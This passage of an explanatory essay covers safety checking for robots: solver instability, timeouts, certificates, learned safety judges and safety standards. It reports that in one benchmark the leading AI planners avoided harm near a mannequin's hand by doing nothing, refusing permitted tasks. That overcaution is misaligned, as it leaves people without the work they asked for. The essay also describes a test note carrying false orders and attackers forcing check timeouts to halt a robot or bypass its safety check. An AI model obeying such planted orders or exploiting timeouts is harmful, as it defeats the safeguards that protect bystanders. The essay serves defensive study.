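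It also helps to run the checker on each plan with several time budgets. More time may turn "unknown" into a definite verdict, but it must never turn "safe" into "unsafe" or the other way round. This test doesn't require knowing the correct verdict, so it works on plans recorded during the robot's ordinary work.

When a check has a time limit, its verdict also depends on what else the computer is doing. In *Reliable Benchmarking*, Beyer, Löwe and Wendler ran two copies of a program verifier side by side. The copies needed 41% more processor time when they shared one physical processor core than when each had its own. With that slowdown, a check that normally takes 80 milliseconds would take about 113 and miss a 100-millisecond deadline.

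In *Reliable Benchmarking*, a talk on the same subject, Wendler, Beyer and Löwe (2026) describe a tool whose developers hadn't noticed that it took 10 seconds longer to start on some machines because of files it had stored there. They also warn that killing a verifier can leave the helper programs it started still running. On a robot, helper programs left over from one timed-out check could slow the next check and make it time out too. They recommend running the verifier in a container that keeps track of every process it starts. The timing tests should run on the robot's computer, with the cameras and motors on.

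The test set can also hide timeouts. Beyer and colleagues left out the programs on which their verifier timed out, because a timeout always takes the same time and would have skewed their comparison of hardware. That was right for their purpose, but if a tester removes the 40 plans that timed out from a set of 1,000 robot plans, the report will wrongly show that the checker met every deadline.

### The same question in different words

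The order in which a camera lists the objects in a room doesn't affect safety, but it can affect whether a check finishes. Many checkers pass their formulas to an *SMT* ("satisfiability modulo theories") *solver*, which handles logic combined with numbers and other kinds of data. These solvers use rules of thumb to choose what to try next, so a change to the formula that doesn't affect its meaning can still change how the search proceeds.

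*Mariposa* measures this *instability* by making equivalent variants of a query. Out of 17,043 queries from six software verification projects, 2.6% were unstable with the newest solver version at the time. Upgrading the solver often made a project less stable, so the tests need repeating after every upgrade.

The problem is worse for difficult queries. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, changed only the order of the statements. They counted a query as unstable if the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as the mean, or if the solver finished some orderings and timed out on others. With the solver Z3, 8% of randomly chosen queries from bounded model checking were unstable, compared with 29% of queries that had already timed out in Z3 or another solver, cvc5. In some cases one ordering took almost 16 minutes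 and another almost no time.

A limit on reasoning depth can cause instability too. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to a cart. Let f(x) be the cart's distance from a line on the floor after x steps. The cart starts beyond the line, and by rule the distance grows with every step. The solver has to apply this rule three times to prove that the cart can't be behind the line after three steps, and the depth limit is 3.

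Adding a second rule that reaches f(2) in a single step but counts as three levels makes the verdict depend on the order of the search. If the solver reaches f(2) with the first rule, it has used two levels and can finish the proof. If it uses the second rule first, it has used three and has to give up.

Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 to measure each term's depth by the shallowest route it has found to that term, regardless of the order in which it found the routes. They tested 100 variants of each of 55 queries from a collection known for instability. Before the change, 27 queries flipped between "proved" and "unknown" across their variants. After the change, only four did, and the number of timeouts hardly changed.

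Other remedies change the formula before it reaches the solver. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) rewrites each query into a standard form. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, traced 78% of the instability in existing query sets to irrelevant facts and designed a filter to remove them. *Sundance* (2026) concludes that such techniques help but none fully solves the problem. Some projects have little instability to begin with. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) lists projects written for the verifier Verus in which between 0 and 1.4% of queries are unstable.

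All these figures come from software verification, so a robot builder has to take measurements on the robot's own formulas. A simple test is to shuffle the facts in each test plan 100 times and record the slowest run. Listing the objects in a fixed order should make the running times more predictable. Removing facts needs more care, because the check may raise a false alarm if a formula leaves out a restriction on how the cart moves, and may approve a collision if it leaves out an obstacle.

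### Inputs that use up the budget

A timeout rate of 0.5% applies only to ordinary use. Someone who wants the check to fail can look for the inputs that take longest, and these may look harmless because checking time is unstable. Anyone who can give the robot instructions or arrange objects in its view has some influence over how long its checks take.

The limit is then a security matter. An attacker who can make a check time out can halt a robot that stops by default, or bypass the safety check at will on a robot that carries on. Stopping is usually less harmful, but not if the robot would block a fire exit.

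To reduce the risk, the robot can refuse plans above a certain length before the check begins and limit how much checking time one person's requests may use. It should also report repeated timeouts instead of silently trying again. Most importantly, the fallback must not depend on a new check, because the attacker could make that check time out too.

### Letting a small program check the answer

Fast solvers are large, complicated programs that contain bugs. Zhang helped develop STORM, a testing tool that found 29 previously unknown critical bugs in seven mature solvers. Such a bug could make a checker approve a plan that is unsafe under the checker's own model.

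If the solver also returns a *certificate*, a proof that a much simpler program can check, we don't have to trust the solver itself. The certificate for an "unsafe" verdict is the counterexample, which the program replays. For a "safe" verdict, it can be an invariant. For the cart that recharges when its charge is exactly 3, the solver might return the set of charges from 3 to 13. The program then confirms that the cart starts inside the set, that each of the 11 charges leads to another charge in it, and that 0 isn't in it.

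If a bug makes the solver return the set from 4 to 13, the program finds that a lap takes the charge from 4 to 3, which is outside the set, and refuses the certificate. So a bug in the solver can keep the robot from being approved, but it can't cause a wrong approval.

Wang and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, apply this idea to planning with actions that take time and can overlap. They certify that a problem is unsolvable, meaning that no plan reaches its goal. If the forbidden state is set as the goal, the certificate shows that nothing the robot does can lead there.

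Their system works like this:

1. A program replaces general actions, such as "carry a pallet to a place", with one action for each pallet and place.
2. A verified program translates the problem into *timed automata*, which are models with a finite number of modes and some clocks.
3. An ordinary model checker, TChecker, searches the automata. If it can't reach the goal, it produces a certificate.
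4. A small verified program checks the certificate, and only then does the system report "unsolvable".

Nobody has to trust the search in step 3, but the translation in step 2 needs its own proof, because a certificate for the wrong automata would prove nothing about the original problem. Wang and Abdulaziz used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to show that every valid plan for the original problem has a matching run in the automata, so if no run reaches the goal, no plan does either.

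Certificates can be extremely long, however, and the search often fails before producing one. Wang and Abdulaziz tested 397 unsolvable problems on a server, with limits of 1,800 seconds and 48 gigabytes of memory per problem. The system proved 75 of them unsolvable. It ran out of time on 176 and out of memory on 135, and it ended without a verdict on the other 11. Most of the problems involved robots with limited batteries carrying pallets along a line. The system proved 68 of the 240 problems unsolvable in the group where the robots had less battery to spare, and none of the 128 in the group where they had more.

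Unverified tools also had trouble with these problems. UPPAAL, which also explores possible states one by one, proved 66 of the 397. The best of the others, nuXmv, proved 146 by searching for invariants. Formally verifying the checker therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for its low score. But half an hour on a server, while acceptable during design, is too long for a robot that has to check plans as it moves.

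The user still has to trust the program in step 1, which nobody has verified yet, as well as the program that reads the problem file, Isabelle's core, the compiler and the hardware. The certificate also doesn't show that the planning problem describes the real warehouse. It doesn't matter much that AI models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the system to numbers, because Isabelle checked them just as it checked the part people wrote.

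### A judge that always answers

Formal checkers need a written model, and they can run out of time. Some developers therefore use a learned judge, a neural network that scores a proposed action based on the scene. It always returns an answer, but that answer is a prediction and doesn't prove that the action is safe.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thoroughly tested examples, a system that puts three gates between a general-purpose AI model and a robot arm. The task gate reviews the user's instruction, and the action gate reviews each action before it starts. The commit gate pauses a long action just before the gripper opens or pours something. Each gate uses a fast decision model that returns a safety score between 0 and 1 in about 1.5 to 2 seconds. The first two gates pass proposals that score above 0.5, and the third requires a score above 0.3.

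To test it, Zhu and colleagues created RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. In some tasks the request itself is harmful, such as putting a phone in water. In others, the robot has to carry a cup around a laptop, stop when a cat jumps into the basket, ignore a note with false orders, or remember an allergy from an earlier conversation. People judged every run and counted dangerous behaviour as harm even if nothing broke, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

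The simulated results are percentages of 276 runs, three for each task. The physical results are numbers of harmful runs out of 13.

| Planner | Harm in simulation, without → with gates | Tasks completed safely in simulation | Harmful runs on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23 → 0.00 | 78.99 → 80.80 | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48 → 1.45 | 72.10 → 78.62 | 5 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06 → 5.80 | 75.00 → 79.71 | 2 → 0 |
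| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23 → 12.68 | 23.19 → 51.09 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

Harm fell for every planner, and none completed fewer tasks safely. This is a very good result, but with no harm in 13 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. With no harm in 276 runs, the upper bound is about 1.1%, but those runs repeat 92 tasks from 19 families, so they are not fully independent.

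It is also unclear how much the gates contributed. The planners with gates received 13 written safety rules that the planners without gates did not. Because of the cost, Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules without the gates. The gate for whole tasks blocked only about half of the unsafe requests, and the two strongest GPT planners refused the other harmful tasks themselves.

The action gate's reported accuracy, 99.95% with GPT-6 Astra, uses the wrong denominator. It covers only approved actions, because rejected ones never ran, and a careful planner proposes few dangerous actions anyway. With the reckless GPT-6 Luna as the planner, accuracy was still above 98%, but the gate approved at least 25 unsafe actions.

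Some hard cases are missing too. GPT-6 Luna moved the arm so unpredictably that Zhu and colleagues left it out of the physical tests. In simulation, they restarted 332 of the 3,312 runs with the object already in the gripper, nearly all of them with the same model. This was reasonable because the benchmark doesn't test grasping, but a user of that model would have to deal with the failed grasps.

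On the physical robot arm, the leading models often avoided harm by doing nothing. None of the four completed either of the two tasks near a mannequin's hand, which were to move a cleaver around it and to pass it a knife. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work immediately.

A formal checker could prove that a cup never passes over a laptop if it has both objects' positions and a rule forbidding this. But somebody would have to think of a rule against giving tomato-flavoured crisps to a person with a tomato allergy, whereas a learned judge may recognise that risk without one. A robot can use both, carrying out a plan only if the formal checker returns "safe" and the judge doesn't flag the plan. The judge can then add false alarms but not wrong approvals. It must not be able to change "unknown" to "safe", because that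 would remove the formal guarantee.

### What a proof about a robot is worth

Even a perfect checker relies on rules, a model and sensor readings, any of which can be wrong. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much this matters. Supporters of formal proof point out that engineers can design machines that are easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. They also note that good mathematical models exist for brakes, motors and batteries, that AI is making proofs easier to produce, and that a small trusted program can check the plans of an untrusted planner.

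Critics reply that the world outside the machine has no complete set of rules. A programmer can prove that two motors never work against each other because both motors are in the model, but proving that a kitchen robot never harms anything would require a model of everything it might harm. Engineering models are also approximations for particular conditions, and builders often allow for what the models leave out by adding generous margins based on experience.

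*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how often the rules and the plans go wrong. It tests the same household robots at three levels. First, a language model translates safety rules into temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always" and "eventually", and a program checks whether each translation means exactly the same as a reference version. Next, the language model writes a plan, and a checker compares it with the rules. Finally, the robot carries out several versions of the plan in a detailed simulator, and the checker examines the resulting tree of movements.

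GPT-5, an older model, translated only 51.4% of the rules correctly. It correctly translated 99.3% of the rules about order, such as turning the oven off after turning it on, but only 36.7% of those about states that must never occur. The best model at this task, DeepSeek V3.1, reached 84.5% overall. If a rule is mistranslated, the checker may produce a valid proof about the wrong rule.

The next two levels differed even more. With formal rules in the prompt, 96.5% of DeepSeek's plans were safe, but only 15.4% of its simulated movements were. For GPT-5, the figures were 73.9% and 10.3%. The drop doesn't directly measure what plan checks miss, because the two levels used different tasks, and Zhan and colleagues chose the later ones for their physical dangers. But plan checks can miss such dangers. In one of their examples, a plan can include turning the oven off without showing whether there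 is kitchen paper next to it.

The last level isn't a complete proof either. Zhan and colleagues built the trees from five trials per task, although they describe this level as covering all possible outcomes. A violation in a tree shows that the simulated robot did something unsafe, but a sixth trial could still produce one if the tree contains none.

These results support the critics on rules and models, but they don't make proofs worthless. If a proof holds whenever assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, then

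P(forbidden state) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails)

where P stands for probability. Suppose that each time a cart approaches a person, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner misses them, a 1 in 100,000 chance that the brakes are too weak, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the person moves faster than the model allows. The total risk is at most about 0.11%, nearly all of it from fast-moving people. The builder should therefore allow for faster people before spending money on better brakes. Engineers can test each assumption separately, which they can't do with a learned judge that gives only a score.

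The sum leaves out assumptions that nobody has written down, such as the load staying on the cart. The critics are right about this, and a longer proof wouldn't help. Trials in the real building, a learned judge or an accident investigation may reveal such assumptions.

### A claim that someone can check

A useful safety claim lists its assumptions and explains what happens when the checker has no answer. For the delivery cart, it might read like this:

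> The cart does not touch a person or an obstacle while it is moving, provided that the scanner detects everyone and everything within 3 metres to within 5 centimetres, nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s, and the cart drives at no more than 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² or more, starting at most 0.1 seconds after the command. Each check covers the 1.3 seconds after a scan: 0.1 seconds until the verdict is due, 0.1 seconds of new motion, 0.1 seconds for the brakes to respond and 1 second of braking. The checker has 50 milliseconds to reach a verdict. The cart carries out the new motion only if the verdict is "safe". If the verdict is "unsafe" or "unknown", or if there is none, the cart makes the stop that the previous check found safe. It stops only in places where it is allowed to remain. In tests on the cart's own computer, the checker returned "safe" for none of 3,000 unsafe plans, and 0.5%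 of its checks timed out. The claim does not cover falling loads, an empty battery or people who walk into the cart when it has stopped.

Safety standards address similar questions. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was updated in 2025. One method it allows is keeping a minimum distance between robot and person. This distance is the sum of how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot travels before it brakes, its braking distance, and the measurement errors. For the cart these are 2.08, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.05 metres, or 2.93 metres in total.

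The standard also adds an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them. The cart's scanner has a range of 3 metres, which leaves only 7 centimetres for this allowance. If the allowance were 0.85 metres, a common figure for an outstretched arm, the cart would have to slow to about 0.7 m/s. The sample claim omits the allowance, although it looks thorough. A warehouse cart would more likely come under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, but the omission would be just as dangerous.

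The wait for the verdict counts as reaction time, so when the cart moves at 1 m/s, every extra 0.1 seconds adds 26 centimetres to the distance it needs.

Under ISO 26262, car developers determine how long a fault can last before it may cause a dangerous event. Within that time, the car has to detect the fault and either reach a safe state or switch to an emergency mode that keeps the risk acceptable until it can reach one. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera system misclassifies a person as a shadow. It would also cover the danger from a correct proof based on a wrong label.

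The standards can also require far lower failure rates than a test of 3,000 plans can show. Safety functions on industrial robots often have to meet performance level d of ISO 13849, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by driving alone, a single cart would have to run for about 340 years without a dangerous failure.
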